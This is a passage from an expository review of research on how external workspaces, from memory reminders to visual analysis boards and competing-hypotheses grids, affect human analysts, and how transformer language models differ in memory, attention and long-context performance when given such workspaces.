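With 65% accuracy from memory and 97% with reminders, the break-even value is about 6.7 points. Below that, people score higher by relying on memory. The untrained participants in the first experiment switched to reminders at about 5.1 points on average, so they gave up points for help they didn't need. They also underestimated their memory, predicting that they would get 47% right without reminders.

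Ngai and Gilbert then tried a very short training in which people predicted their score on each of five practice trials and afterwards saw their actual score. In the first experiment, with 164 people, this halved the average bias towards reminders, from 1.6 points to 0.8. In the second, with 416 people, the average bias did not fall, but the training brought people closer to their own break-even value, whether they had been using reminders too much or too little. The average distance from that value fell from 2.4 points to 2.0. This effect was small (*d* = 0.26), and Ngai and Gilbert had not preregistered the analysis. Making predictions without seeing the scores did not bring people significantly closer to their break-even value.

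Habit also affects how often people write things down. Chiappe and colleagues gave some students hard practice sets of six to ten letters and others easy sets of two to six. After hard practice, 24% wrote down every later set, even those with two letters, compared with 6% after easy practice. The extra writing did not make them more accurate overall.

Over-reliance in these experiments means giving something up to get help one doesn't need. The reminders were always accurate, so learning how good one's memory is might not protect anyone from an inserted word. To guard against that, people need to know how reliable the store is. Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2022) found in *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation* that people were less susceptible to a change in their file after learning that someone had altered it before. Pereira (2021) reports in *Susceptibility to External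 Memory Store Manipulation* that warning people the file will be unavailable later can also help.

### From word lists to reports

Word lists are useful because researchers know exactly what the source contained. They can give people a store or withhold it, and they can plant an error in it and check whether the error reaches the answer. They can also measure coverage (the share of source words that appear in the answer) separately from faithfulness (the share of words in the answer that came from the source). Suppose someone types 19 words into a file, the experimenter adds one that wasn't on the list, and the person copies all 20 into the answer. Coverage is 19/19, or 100%, and faithfulness is 19/20, or 95%. Hardly anyone would get near that coverage from memory alone. Faithfulness depends entirely on what is in the file, because the person copies the whole answer from it.

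Writing a report requires much more than the tasks in these experiments. As Richmond and colleagues note, much of the research uses word lists, letter strings or numbers, and the participants are often students who spend an hour or so on the task. They don't have to decide which words are relevant, reconcile two that conflict or paraphrase them, and a writer can depart from the sources at any of these steps. They also don't have to infer anything, since a word was either on the list or not. A Crescent analyst with a perfect record of all the reports would still have to judge whether they support a conclusion.

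## Experiments on people who analyse documents in visual workspaces

Remembering words and letters is only a small part of an analyst's work. Other researchers have given people complete intelligence exercises, in which they must find the relevant documents, connect them and report a conclusion. Larger displays and different tools often change how people work on these exercises, but have rarely made their conclusions measurably better.

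### Documents left in view

In *Space to Think*, Andrews (2011) observed five people from a government laboratory as they looked for a hidden plot in about 230 invented news stories. They worked at a bank of monitors with a combined 33 megapixels, enough to keep many documents open and legible at once. One of them, a developer of analysis software, used a specialised program and left half the display almost empty. The other four were practising analysts with only basic tools such as WordPad, and they soon began to treat the windows like sheets of paper. They laid out important documents with the full text showing, piled up those that might matter, and made groups for particular people or organisations.

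Andrews argues that the space helped the analysts remember and organise information. While looking back over documents she had read, one analyst noticed a name that had since come up again. She had forgotten it because it seemed unimportant the first time. The name connected two documents and led her, correctly, to focus on that person. She could make the connection only because the full text was still in view, since a summary written earlier would probably have left the name out.

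An analyst began another group of documents as "background", but as she learned more she came to regard the same documents as the critical ones. Leaving a group without a written heading allows this kind of revision.

The layout also didn't show which documents the analysts had read and rejected, so these looked the same as documents nobody had opened. Some analysts found the same rejected documents several times and had to check whether they had read them.

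The forgotten name matches the search prediction, but it is a single incident. Everyone in this study used the large display, and Andrews did not score their conclusions.

### Do the conclusions improve?

Andrews had already given the same exercise to eight students, four with a 17-inch monitor and four with the large display. The fastest student took just under an hour and a half, and the slowest took close to three and a half hours. Scores varied just as widely, and neither time nor accuracy differed significantly between the displays.

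In a later experiment, 16 people had two hours to work out a planned biological attack from 58 reports. Half could see the whole workspace on the large display, while the others had to scroll around it on a small one. People with the large display built an average of 15.75 groups and timelines, compared with 9 on the small one. About 30% of the structures on the large display had some internal order, such as a sequence of dates, compared with 8% on the small one. But the people with the large display scored no better. Andrews subtracted a point for every wrong person, place or event, so people could not raise their scores just by naming more.

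Lisle, Davidson and colleagues, in *Spaces to Think*, compared a small monitor, a monitor eight times as large, and a three-dimensional space where people could place documents all around them. They simulated all three in the same headset, so its weight and image quality could not explain any difference. Twelve students used all three displays, each for a different exercise, and reported who was planning what, when and where. One of the exercises was the Sign of the Crescent.

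The display had no significant effect on the scores (F = 0.375, p = 0.691). F is the ratio of the variation between displays to the remaining variation, and would be around 1 by chance alone. But the students were significantly less frustrated in the three-dimensional space than with the small monitor, and none of them ranked the small monitor first. They also spent less time on the task with the small monitor than with the large one, which Lisle and colleagues take as a sign that they wanted to be done with it.

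*Linking Unstructured Evidence to Structured Observations* (Waldner, Geymayer and colleagues, 2020) tested a tool for recording findings. Ten people used a graph, a diagram of labelled points joined by lines. Each point could link to the passage it came from. Another ten typed notes in a text editor. Both groups had six monitors and one hour to find a terrorist plot in about 4,500 articles, of which only 13 were relevant. Two people with the graph and three with the text editor found part of the plot.

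These results are almost no evidence of which tool is better. Three of the ten text editor users succeeded, so at least nine of the ten graph users would have had to succeed for the difference to be significant on Fisher's exact test. The other studies could also reliably detect only large effects. With two groups of eight, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if *d* is at least about 1.5, nearly twice the usual threshold for a large effect. Lisle and colleagues tested everyone on every display, which makes smaller effects detectable, but with 12 people *d* would still have to be about 0.9. Their three exercises also differed so much in difficulty that the choice of exercise affected scores far more than the display did.

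So these studies could have missed a moderate or even a fairly large benefit. An effect as large as that of writing down eight letters (*d* = 2.70) would probably have shown up in at least some of them. One reason it did not may be that nobody had to work without an external store. Andrews's students with the small monitor took notes on paper and copied whole articles into a file, and Waldner and colleagues' comparison group had a text editor and six monitors. Because these experiments compare more space with less, or one kind of workspace with another, they are better evidence about whether spatial form helps than about whether having a workspace helps at all.

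The difficulty of the tasks also matters, because arranging documents cannot help people connect evidence they have not found. *How Sensemaking Tools Influence Display Space Usage* (Geymayer, Waldner and colleagues, 2017) reports that people in the experiment with the graph opened an average of only 1.3 of the 13 relevant articles when using the graph and 1.6 when using the text editor. Seven of the 20 opened none. The five people who discovered part of the plot had opened an average of 41 documents, compared with 27 for the rest, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.081).

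But the difficulty of finding documents cannot explain every null result. Lisle and colleagues gave their students only 24 documents per exercise, including all the relevant ones. For the Crescent, that removes nearly all the irrelevant reports and leaves mainly the work of connecting the rest, where a spatial layout should help most. Scores still did not differ significantly between displays.

### Finding a document and finding a connection

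On the search prediction, these studies give better evidence that a workspace makes items easier to find than that people miss fewer of them.

After each session, Lisle and colleagues described a document and asked the student to find it. Students took less time with the large monitor than with the small one (p = 0.038), though the overall difference between the three displays was not quite significant (p = 0.056). In the three-dimensional space, their most common method was to remember where they had put the document. With the small monitor, most used the search bar or went through the files one by one.

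Waldner and colleagues' graph also seems to have reduced searching. Its users made 18 keyword searches on average, compared with 35 for people with the text editor (p = 0.002), yet both groups opened about 21 different documents. Geymayer and colleagues report that the graph's users found it easier to return to relevant passages, rating this 4.5 out of 5, compared with 3.7 for the text editor group. The graph's users could click links, while most people with the text editor had typed file names by hand.

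Neither experiment shows that people connected more of the evidence. Geymayer and colleagues do cite one positive result, from Goyal and colleagues in 2013. People who saw a visual display of the names and other items that documents had in common did significantly better at sensemaking than people who had only a note-taking tool. The display supplied possible connections, which analysts using a large empty screen have to make themselves.

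Studies of learning are also more encouraging. Waldner and colleagues cite several in which graphical structures, including *concept maps* (diagrams in which lines connect related ideas), worked better than note-taking. They also report that grouping similar concepts in such a structure helps people learn. However, remembering how ideas fit together is different from working out whether 40 reports support a conclusion, so a map that improves a student's test score may not make the claims in an essay any better supported.

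### Empty cells and irrelevant relations

The evidence for the guidance prediction is much stronger. In *Learning by Constructing Collaborative Representations*, Suthers and Hundhausen (2001) asked 30 pairs of students to investigate why a neurological disease was unusually common on Guam. The students read 15 pages and could not go back to earlier pages. As they read, they recorded facts, possible causes, and whether each fact supported or contradicted each cause.

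*The Effects of Representation on Students' Elaborations in Collaborative Inquiry* (Suthers and Hundhausen, 2002) compared pairs of students using three kinds of software. One had a matrix with facts down the side, causes along the top and an empty cell for every combination. Another had a graph in which students drew links between facts and causes, and the third was a plain word processor. If the pairs were divided evenly, each group had ten, which is a reasonable size. The researchers listed 22 relations they thought a scientist would have noted and compared the students' records with that list.

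| Average per pair | Matrix | Graph | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant talk and actions that concerned evidence | 27% | 15% | 10% |
| Relations recorded | 47.5 | 9.2 | 15.0 |
| Share of the 22 listed relations that the pair recorded | 63% | 25% | 31% |
| Relations discussed in the essay | 11.2 | 10.1 | 9.9 |

The empty cells clearly prompted students to think about evidence, but also to fill in cells that did not matter. Pairs using the matrix recorded an average of 47.5 relations. About 14 of these were on the list, which is 63% of the listed relations, and roughly 34 were not. Listed relations therefore made up about 29% of those recorded in the matrix, compared with 60% in the graph and 45% in the text. The matrix gave the best coverage but the least selective record. The other 34 relations were not necessarily false, since students could also mark a cell with a question mark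 if they were unsure or thought the items were unrelated. But some pairs filled in whole rows or columns late in the session with hardly any discussion.

After reading, the students switched off the screen, took a test and wrote an essay with their partner. The three groups' test scores were almost identical, at 69%, 69% and 68%. Essays scored 79 out of 173 in the matrix group, 68 in the graph group and 60 in the text group, but scores varied so much within each group that these differences were not significant. All three groups discussed about ten relations, regardless of how many they had recorded.

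The groups differed more in how much of their records they used in the essay. Students who had used the graph included 55% of their recorded items, compared with 36% for the matrix. Suthers and Hundhausen suggest that drawing links made students decide which relations were worth recording, whereas the matrix prompted them to consider every relation. If so, a workspace that requires fewer entries may influence the report more. However, graph users could also have included a larger share simply because they had recorded fewer items.

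### A grid against confirmation bias

Intelligence agencies use a workspace that should guide attention usefully, the *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (ACH). Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed it to reduce *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The analyst draws a grid with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then marks whether the evidence is consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. The analyst judges the hypothesis with the least evidence against it to be the most likely, even if another has more evidence in its favour.

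In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to learn and use ACH or to work as they liked. The analysts judged which of four tribes a man belonged to. They knew how large each tribe was and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each. Nine of the 25 analysts assigned to ACH chose the right tribe (36%), as did eight of the 24 others who gave an answer (33%).

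The method did change what the analysts paid attention to. Only three of those using ACH took the sizes of the tribes into account, compared with 13 of the 25 without it. ACH gives no guidance on such *base rates*, meaning how common each possibility is before one looks at the evidence. Here they mattered a great deal:

| Tribe | Share of the population | Probability after the evidence | Second figure divided by the first |
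|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Bango | 20% | 15% | 0.75 |
| Conda | 30% | 46% | 1.5 |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% | 0.7 |

The last column shows how strongly the evidence alone favours each tribe. By that measure Acanda and Conda are about equally likely, and Conda is the clear answer only because of the tribes' sizes. An analyst who leaves base rates out of the grid can fill in every cell sensibly and still have no good reason to choose Conda.

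The experiment is a better test of ACH as a method than of grids in general. Sixteen of the 25 analysts in the comparison group drew a grid without being told to, and only five of those trained in ACH followed its rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis. The analysts also had to give one answer from tidy figures, not write a report from many documents.

Other tests have given ACH little support. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, compared the probability judgments of analysts trained and untrained in ACH, and found that ACH may make such judgments less consistent with each other and less accurate. Maegherman and colleagues found no benefit among 191 law students judging a suspect's guilt, though only about a third of those trained in ACH said they had used the grid. In an earlier study of 24 people, Lehner and colleagues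 found that ACH reduced confirmation bias among participants without experience of analysis, but not among those with it.

### The same evidence in three layouts

Most of these comparisons change several things at once, such as the tool, the training and the amount of information shown. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) came closer to isolating the effect of layout. In that study, 161 university students and staff received the same 12 pieces of evidence about two hypotheses in one of three forms: an ACH grid, the same grid turned on its side so that each hypothesis had a row, or a paragraph of text for each hypothesis.

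The researchers chose the evidence so that people who counted only what supported each hypothesis would pick A, while people who considered the evidence against it would pick B. Among people with the ACH grid, 62% chose A, compared with 67% of those with text and only 39% of those with the turned grid. The difference between the three layouts was significant (p = 0.009).

This is the clearest sign in these experiments that visual form can matter when the information stays the same. But the ordinary ACH grid made little difference, so a grid is not automatically better than text. The researchers suggest that people find it easier to read along a row and to consider one hypothesis at a time. That can't be the whole explanation, because the paragraphs also dealt with one hypothesis at a time and produced the most choices of A. Perhaps people need both the order and the alignment of the cells,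 but the experiment did not separate their effects. The result also comes from a single problem with two answers, and the layout did not affect whether people took account of the credibility of the evidence.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel also mention a 2008 study by Cook and Smallman, which found that graphical displays reduced the attention naval personnel paid to confirming evidence. This result and the one from the turned grid support the spatial version of the guidance prediction, but neither shows that people who use such displays write reports with fewer unsupported claims.

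### Reading the workspace instead of the sources

Sarrafzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues, in *Knowledge Graphs versus Hierarchies*, found good evidence that people consult the workspace in place of the sources, which is the first half of the substitution prediction. They gave 26 people ready-made diagrams of Wikipedia articles on two topics, Canadian history and the politics of Iran and Russia. Each person used a *knowledge graph* of linked people, places and institutions for one topic and a tree of article headings for the other. In the graph, people clicked on an item and then hovered over a connected one to see the sentences that linked the two. In the tree, they clicked on a heading to see the section under it. Both diagrams also linked to the full articles.

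People opened an article 1.6 times on average with the graph and 4.9 times with the tree, a highly significant difference. They spent 131 seconds reading articles with the graph and 1,228 with the tree. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the 900-second limit on each task, so the number of times people opened an article is the safer measure. Their answers were no worse with the graph, with average marks of 0.74 out of 1 compared with 0.43 with the tree, though this difference was not significant.

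These marks come closer to measuring faithfulness than most of the scores in this research. Participants had to support their answers with sentences from the diagram or the articles, and a simple answer counted as correct only if the supporting passage was correct too. For the longer questions, two assessors gave an overall mark, so it is unclear how many individual claims the articles supported.

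The experiment does not show whether errors in a workspace pass into the answers, which is the second half of the prediction. A program extracted the graph's items and relations, and Sarrafzadeh and colleagues then corrected minor errors by hand, so people who relied on the graph had an accurate record that quoted its sources. If the graph had contained a wrong relation, people who opened only one or two articles would have had few chances to notice it. The experiment also had no group with the articles alone, so it cannot show whether either of the two visual structures it compared is better than none.

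A workspace does not always draw people away from the sources. On Andrews's large display, documents made up most of the workspace, and people could check one by turning their heads. Eye-tracking recordings suggest that they looked back at documents more often than people with the small display, though Andrews could analyse only a few recordings. In Waldner and colleagues' experiment, people with the graph reopened documents 8.4 times on average, and people with the text editor did so 5.6 times. The graph users may not have checked documents more often, however, because people with the text editor left more documents open and could look at them again without reopening them.

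One of Andrews's participants did the opposite. As she read the 58 reports, she closed each one and put a note of a few keywords in its place on the large display. She arranged the notes by location, but she had written them before she knew what would matter. By the end she had a collection of names and locations without the events that connected them, and her score was low. Even accurate notes could have this effect, because the details she left out were no longer in front of her.

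## What language models have in place of working memory and visual attention

A language model with 40 reports in its context window has every word of them available until it finishes writing, unlike the analyst who replaced her reports with keywords. But the model has other limits, and whether the four predictions about people also apply to models depends on those limits.

### How a transformer reads

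Almost all current language models are *transformers*, a kind of neural network. The network first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that reflects both the token and its place in the sequence. It then updates the vectors through a fixed stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer adds information from earlier tokens to every token's vector, a step called *attention*, and then processes each vector separately. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

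Attention works like a lookup that returns a blend of everything in the context instead of a single entry. For each token *i*, the layer computes a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It compares the token's query with the keys of all tokens up to that point, then averages their values according to how well they match:

weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ≤ᵢ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ≤ᵢ weight(i, j) × vⱼ

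Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, and the weights for each token add up to 1. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) defines attention more generally, but still as a weighted average over the text so far.

Suppose the model is processing the carpet order. The passage about the carpet seller's explosives has a match score (the number inside the exponential) of 3, and nine unrelated passages score 0. The relevant passage gets exp(3) / (exp(3) + 9) = 69% of the weight. With 39 unrelated passages, it gets 34%. With nine similar passages that score 2, it gets 23%. A real layer makes many such lookups in parallel, and training can make them more selective. If all the scores doubled, the relevant passage would get 91% among the 39 unrelated passages but 45% among the nine similar ones.

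A layer of the model compares a token with all the earlier ones in a single operation, whether they are next to it or 30 reports back. A person at a board can keep only about four things in mind and has to move her eyes from card to card. In the example with ten facts, putting the carpet order beside the explosives therefore saved the analyst several inspections but saves the model none.

The model has two restrictions that the analyst doesn't. Information flows only forwards, so the vectors for the first report can't contain anything from the second. An analyst who learns that a name matters can reread an old report with that in mind, but the model's vectors for the old report don't change, so the model has to make the connection at a later token. The number of layers is also fixed. If each link in a chain depends on the one before, the model needs successive layers to follow it, and a long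 enough chain will need more layers than the model has.

### Why written steps help

Writing intermediate steps lets a language model perform more computation in sequence than its fixed number of layers would otherwise allow. The last layer's output becomes a token, which then enters the first layer as part of the input. A model with 80 layers that answers immediately can perform at most 80 layers of computation in sequence. If it writes 100 tokens first, it can perform up to 80 × 101 = 8,080. Each result also stays in the text, where all later tokens can use it.

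Merrill and Sabharwal analyzed which problems some transformer could in principle solve for inputs of every length (*n* tokens), depending on how many intermediate tokens it may write.

| Intermediate tokens | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of a fixed depth can solve |
| About log *n* | At most the problems a computer can solve with working storage proportional to log *n* |
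| About *n* | All problems that require tracking a fixed number of possible states, and some harder ones |
| Any polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³ | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The table follows from a general result about transformers and Turing machines, the standard simplified model of a computer. A transformer can do anything a Turing machine can do in *t* steps by using about *t* intermediate tokens. Conversely, a Turing machine can reproduce anything a transformer does with *t* intermediate tokens, using storage proportional to *t* + log *n*.

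Deciding whether a list of one-way links contains a path from one point to another closely resembles intelligence analysis. An analyst faces this problem when she wants to know whether a chain of calls and payments leads from a coordinator to an apartment in Queens. A transformer that answers immediately can't solve it for lists of all lengths. If *n* is the length of the list, generating about log *n* intermediate tokens is not enough either, but about *n*² tokens are enough.

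The proofs of what transformers cannot do assume arithmetic precision that grows only with the logarithm of the text length, and many of the examples also rely on widely believed but unproven conjectures about which classes of problem differ. The proofs of what transformers can do use an idealised attention that divides its weight equally among the tokens it selects, and slightly altered versions of two standard components. They show only that suitable model weights exist, not that training would find them. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises a result by Li and colleagues that supports the same conclusion under different assumptions. With finite precision and a constant number of layers, chain of thought lets a transformer solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need many more layers.

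The theory gives a reason, unrelated to human memory, to expect workspaces to help. A model that writes out groups and links before its report performs extra steps and can build on the results. A human-built workspace adds no such steps, but it supplies results that the model would otherwise have to compute. The theory gives no reason to prefer a spatial layout in either case, because it deals with the number of tokens and not their arrangement. It also concerns exact answers to formal problems, so it doesn't predict whether a report will contain unsupported claims.

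The form in which a model writes its steps may matter less than one would expect. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 40 kinds of task, such as sorting and finding routes through networks. Accuracy was 17.2% when the models reasoned in ordinary language, 17.4% when they wrote a program and worked through it themselves, and 48.8% when a computer ran the program. Changing from prose to code gained 0.15 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.30 to 0.61), while running the code gained about 31 points. The six models included small and older ones, such as GPT-4o mini, and none of the tasks involved documents. But the comparison separates two things that a workspace usually combines, a new form for the material and a transfer of work to something more reliable, and only the transfer helped. Software that rejects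 notes without a source would transfer work in this way, while tidying the notes would only change their form.

### Choices that leave no trace

People can also keep a thought to themselves and return to it later, but a chat assistant often can't. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) examines where an assistant might keep a secret number during a guessing game. The network's weights are the same for all users. The system saves the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, but these follow entirely from the text and the weights. Hidden reasoning could contain the number, but many systems delete that reasoning after each reply. Some newer ones keep it. If the assistant says it has chosen a number but hasn't written it anywhere, no number exists.

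*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves that some tasks are impossible for an assistant that sees only the conversation. Suppose the assistant is hosting a game of hangman, the visible letters are "ca_", and the player guesses T. The host should accept the guess if the word is "cat" and reject it if the word is "car". The assistant has the same input in both cases, so it is equally likely to accept the guess whichever word it supposedly chose, and it can't be sure of answering correctly in both.

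Experimental results are consistent with the proof. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10 and then asked, in separate conversations, whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. If a model had chosen a number, the probabilities of "yes" would add up to 1. For 11 of the models they added up to less than 0.05, because the models nearly always said no. In November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games with ChatGPT's voice mode, using five-digit numbers. In every game it contradicted its earlier answers, first doing so between the fourth and seventh turns.

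Writing the secret down helps, though not always enough. Baldelli and colleagues restored consistency by giving models private notes. Kocakir and Ugurdag report that the notes brought consistency to as much as 100% in Hangman, but one model reached only 16–20% when it played a patient with a secret illness. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer up to 250 questions comparing a secret object with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. It finished without contradicting itself in 13.5% of games. This rose to 21% when the researchers named the object at each step, and to 27.5% when they also supplied the correct rankings of objects by properties such as size and weight. They conclude that the missing hidden state is the main obstacle. But GPT-4o still contradicted itself in nearly three-quarters of games even when given the object and the rankings, so it must also have had trouble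 using that information.

The Crescent doesn't require the model to invent a secret, and any conclusion that follows from the reports can be drawn from them again later. The lack of a hidden state matters more where the reports allow more than one interpretation. If a phone call could concern either the train or the Stock Exchange, a model that hasn't written down an interpretation may link the call to one plot in one reply and to the other in the next. A workspace would preserve the model's choice, whether or not it was right.

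### Similar items, long inputs and position

A model may not use information correctly even when it fits in the context window. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested this by adapting a memory experiment on *proactive interference*, in which older information disrupts the recall of newer information. Models read a stream of pairs such as "visual art: Pollock" and "tools: hammer". Each of 46 categories received between 3 and 400 values in turn, and the models had to give the last value for each category.

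Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of values:

accuracy ≈ a − b × log(values per category)

Going from 100 values to 200 therefore reduced accuracy about as much as going from 4 to 8. Length alone can't explain the decline. In another test, the stream stayed the same length and only the number of categories in the question changed. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick got nearly everything right with two categories but less than 5% right with 46.

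When models erred under little interference, they tended to give a value from just before the last one, but as interference grew, they increasingly gave values that had never appeared in the stream. Intelligence reports contain many similar names, dates and payments, though they don't update the same fact hundreds of times. A model that confuses these details may misreport its source by attributing a real payment to the wrong man or inventing an amount.

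Wang and Sun also changed the order of the stream. When the sequence was regular instead of random, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a threshold that differed between models, then collapsed. So the arrangement of the same material can greatly affect a model's accuracy, even though attention reaches every token at once. This is the best reason in these tests to expect something like the search prediction to hold for models, and an ordered list is enough to produce the effect.

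Other remedies helped less. Telling a model to forget the earlier values gained under ten percentage points at 100 values per category, and models that wrote out their reasoning generally did no better than those that didn't. A fake exchange in the middle of the stream did help. In it, someone asked for the current values and received an answer, as if that task were over. Among open models, larger ones resisted interference better (p = 0.005), but context window size made no significant difference (p = 0.886).

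Wang and Sun see a parallel with human working memory, because people with a larger working memory also resist interference better. They acknowledge that people's accuracy levels off as old values accumulate, whereas the models' accuracy kept falling towards zero. The parallel may also be looser than they suggest. In the attention formula, similar items take weight from each other however many the model can store, so accuracy could fall as items become more similar even in a model that can store many.

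Longer inputs can reduce a model's accuracy even when it finds the right passage. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), two small open models could repeat the relevant information from inputs of up to about 30,000 tokens with little loss, but their accuracy in solving problems with it dropped much further. Chroma, which makes databases for AI applications, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that they became less reliable as inputs grew. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu and colleagues found that models answered best when the relevant document was at the beginning or end of the input and did worse when it was in the middle.

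Newer models have surpassed many of these results. A common test hides eight nearly identical requests in a very long conversation and asks the model to reproduce the reply to one of them. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports March 2026 scores of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 at a million tokens, 36.6% for GPT-5.4 between 512,000 and a million, and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro at a million. Six months later, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores for that model of 96.3% between 512,000 and a million tokens and 100% between 256,000 and 512,000.

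Progress is uneven across models and tasks. On Google's version of the test, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists a score of 91.8% at 128,000 tokens but only 54% at a million. Its *Gemini 3.7 Flash* lists 97% for that newer model at 128,000 tokens. The GraphWalks test is closer to an analyst's work, because the model has to follow links through a long list of connections. It is scored out of 100 using F1, which penalises both missing and wrong answers. The website Agentpedia reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 fell from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at a million, and Claude Opus 4.8 from 85.9 to 68.1.

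The 40 short reports of the Crescent fill a tiny part of a million-token context window. A workspace should therefore add little as a memory aid for the strongest models of late 2026 on this exercise. It is more useful to a smaller model, or to any model that has to follow connections through thousands of documents.

### How a board becomes tokens

A model can receive a workspace as an image or as text. Models that accept images usually divide each one into small square patches, which a separate network, the image encoder, turns into vectors that the language model processes along with those for words. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. If the model merges each block of four patches into one token, the image takes 1,024 tokens. That leaves at most 44 tokens for each of the 23 relevant Crescent reports, while a report of 100 words takes around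 130 tokens as text. Small print is clearly at risk, but these figures don't show how much would be lost, because an image token can hold more than one word.

People see sharply only in the centre of their vision, and the rest of a board appears as blurred shapes that help them choose where to look next. A model receives all the patches of an image at once, usually at the same resolution, and can't choose where to look unless its software lets it crop or enlarge the image. Each patch carries information about its position, so the model has the information to tell which cards are close together, but it has to learn from training that those cards are probably related. How accurately models read diagrams has to be measured by experiment.

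Serialising the board as text keeps the wording intact but changes what the model can know about the layout.

| On the board | As a list of groups | As a list with coordinates | As an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of each report | Exact | Exact | Depends on resolution |
| Membership of a group | Stated | Worked out from the numbers | Worked out from positions and borders |
| Distance between cards | Lost | Worked out from the numbers | Present in the patch positions |
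| A card between two groups | Repeated or put in one group | Kept | Kept |
| Reading order | Added by the writer of the list | Added by the writer of the list | Usually row by row |

Coordinates preserve the layout but make it harder to use. If one card is at (120, 340) and another is at (135, 352), the model has to calculate the distance between them, √(15² + 12²) ≈ 19, to determine that they are close, and 23 cards form 253 pairs. In Larkin and Simon's terms, the board and the list of coordinates are informationally but not computationally equivalent. A list of groups gives the model the conclusion a person would have drawn from the distances.

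Lists also impose an order that the board didn't have. Because order and position affect models, two lists made from the same board could lead to different reports. An experiment that compares an image of a board with only one list couldn't separate the effect of the layout from the effect of the list's order.

### The case for a common principle

The analogy with people may still be useful despite these differences. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, argue that external aids help people and models for the same reason. They take the argument from the psychologist Donald Norman, who pointed out that a shopping list replaces the hard task of recalling items with the easy one of recognising them, without enlarging anyone's memory. They argue that an AI agent working on a large program similarly does better with stored notes about the project, written procedures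 and fixed formats for using tools, even if the model itself stays the same. They offer this as a design principle, to be judged by how reliable the resulting systems are, and don't claim that models think as people do.

The argument requires only that some forms of a task suit the model better than others, not that the model has a working memory of four items. The effect of order on interference shows that some forms do suit it better. The argument is strongest when work continues beyond a single context window. OpenAI says that summarising a long session can leave out details such as why an attempted fix failed, so GPT-6 Astra can keep notes between windows and search earlier windows. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether models can work out how unfamiliar environments function. Simon Willison's blog post *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 99.9% on this test with software that preserved its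 reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, and 62.7% with the standard software. The two setups differ in more than one way, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of preserving reasoning, but it suggests that models can benefit greatly from an external record.

A model that writes one report from 40 documents already has them in its context, so a workspace doesn't turn recall into recognition. The common principle also doesn't predict which form of workspace will help, or whether the gain will be in faithfulness. Intermediate tokens and an analyst's spatial arrangement both store results for later use, so North and colleagues are partly right to claim that they play the same role. But the tokens also provide serial computation that the model would otherwise lack, and they do so without any spatial arrangement.

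The table compares the premise behind each prediction with what models actually do.

| Prediction | Premise about the reasoner | Do models meet it? | What they have instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | Can hold only a few items at once | No | A large context window in which similar items interfere and accuracy can fall with length, though much less in the best recent models; a fixed number of layers per token, which written steps extend |
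| Search | Looks at items one after another, with effort each time | No | Simultaneous comparison with all earlier tokens; sensitivity to order and position; difficulty following long chains of links |
| Guidance, in its spatial form | Sees position, size and closeness before reading | Not from a list of groups; partly from an image | Headings, labels and order that change the probability of what comes next; patch positions whose meaning the model has to learn |
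| Substitution | Is reluctant to recheck the sources | Not in the human sense, since looking back takes no extra effort | Attention divided between workspace and sources when the model has both; no way to check when it has only the workspace |

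## Experiments in which a person's workspace guides the model

The most direct test of a human-built workspace is Tang and colleagues' 2024 experiment with the Crescent board. Reports by OpenAI's GPT-4o earned an average of 34.4% of the available points when the model had only the 40 Crescent documents, and 84.2% when it also had nearly everything on the board. The increase is too large to be due to chance, but its cause is much less clear because the researchers had built the board from the answer key.

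### Eleven versions of a prompt

Tang and colleagues used a program to extract the board's contents from Miro and sorted them into highlights, notes, groups and links. They then wrote 11 prompts, each with a different selection of these elements. In each, they told GPT-4o to imagine it was an FBI agent predicting a terrorist threat, and asked for a summary, a section on each sub-point and a conclusion.

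They ran each prompt ten times, raising the *temperature* from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. Higher temperatures make a model's choice of tokens more random. GPT-4o then graded the reports at a temperature of 0, using the 33-point list.

| What GPT-4o received | Total | Who | When | Where | What |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 documents | 34.4% | 20% | 27% | 33% | 56% |
| All 40, with highlights | 46.4% | 51% | 27% | 27% | 62% |
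| All 40, with notes | 48.8% | 35% | 92% | 32% | 54% |
| All 40, with links | 44.4% | 28% | 69% | 28% | 61% |
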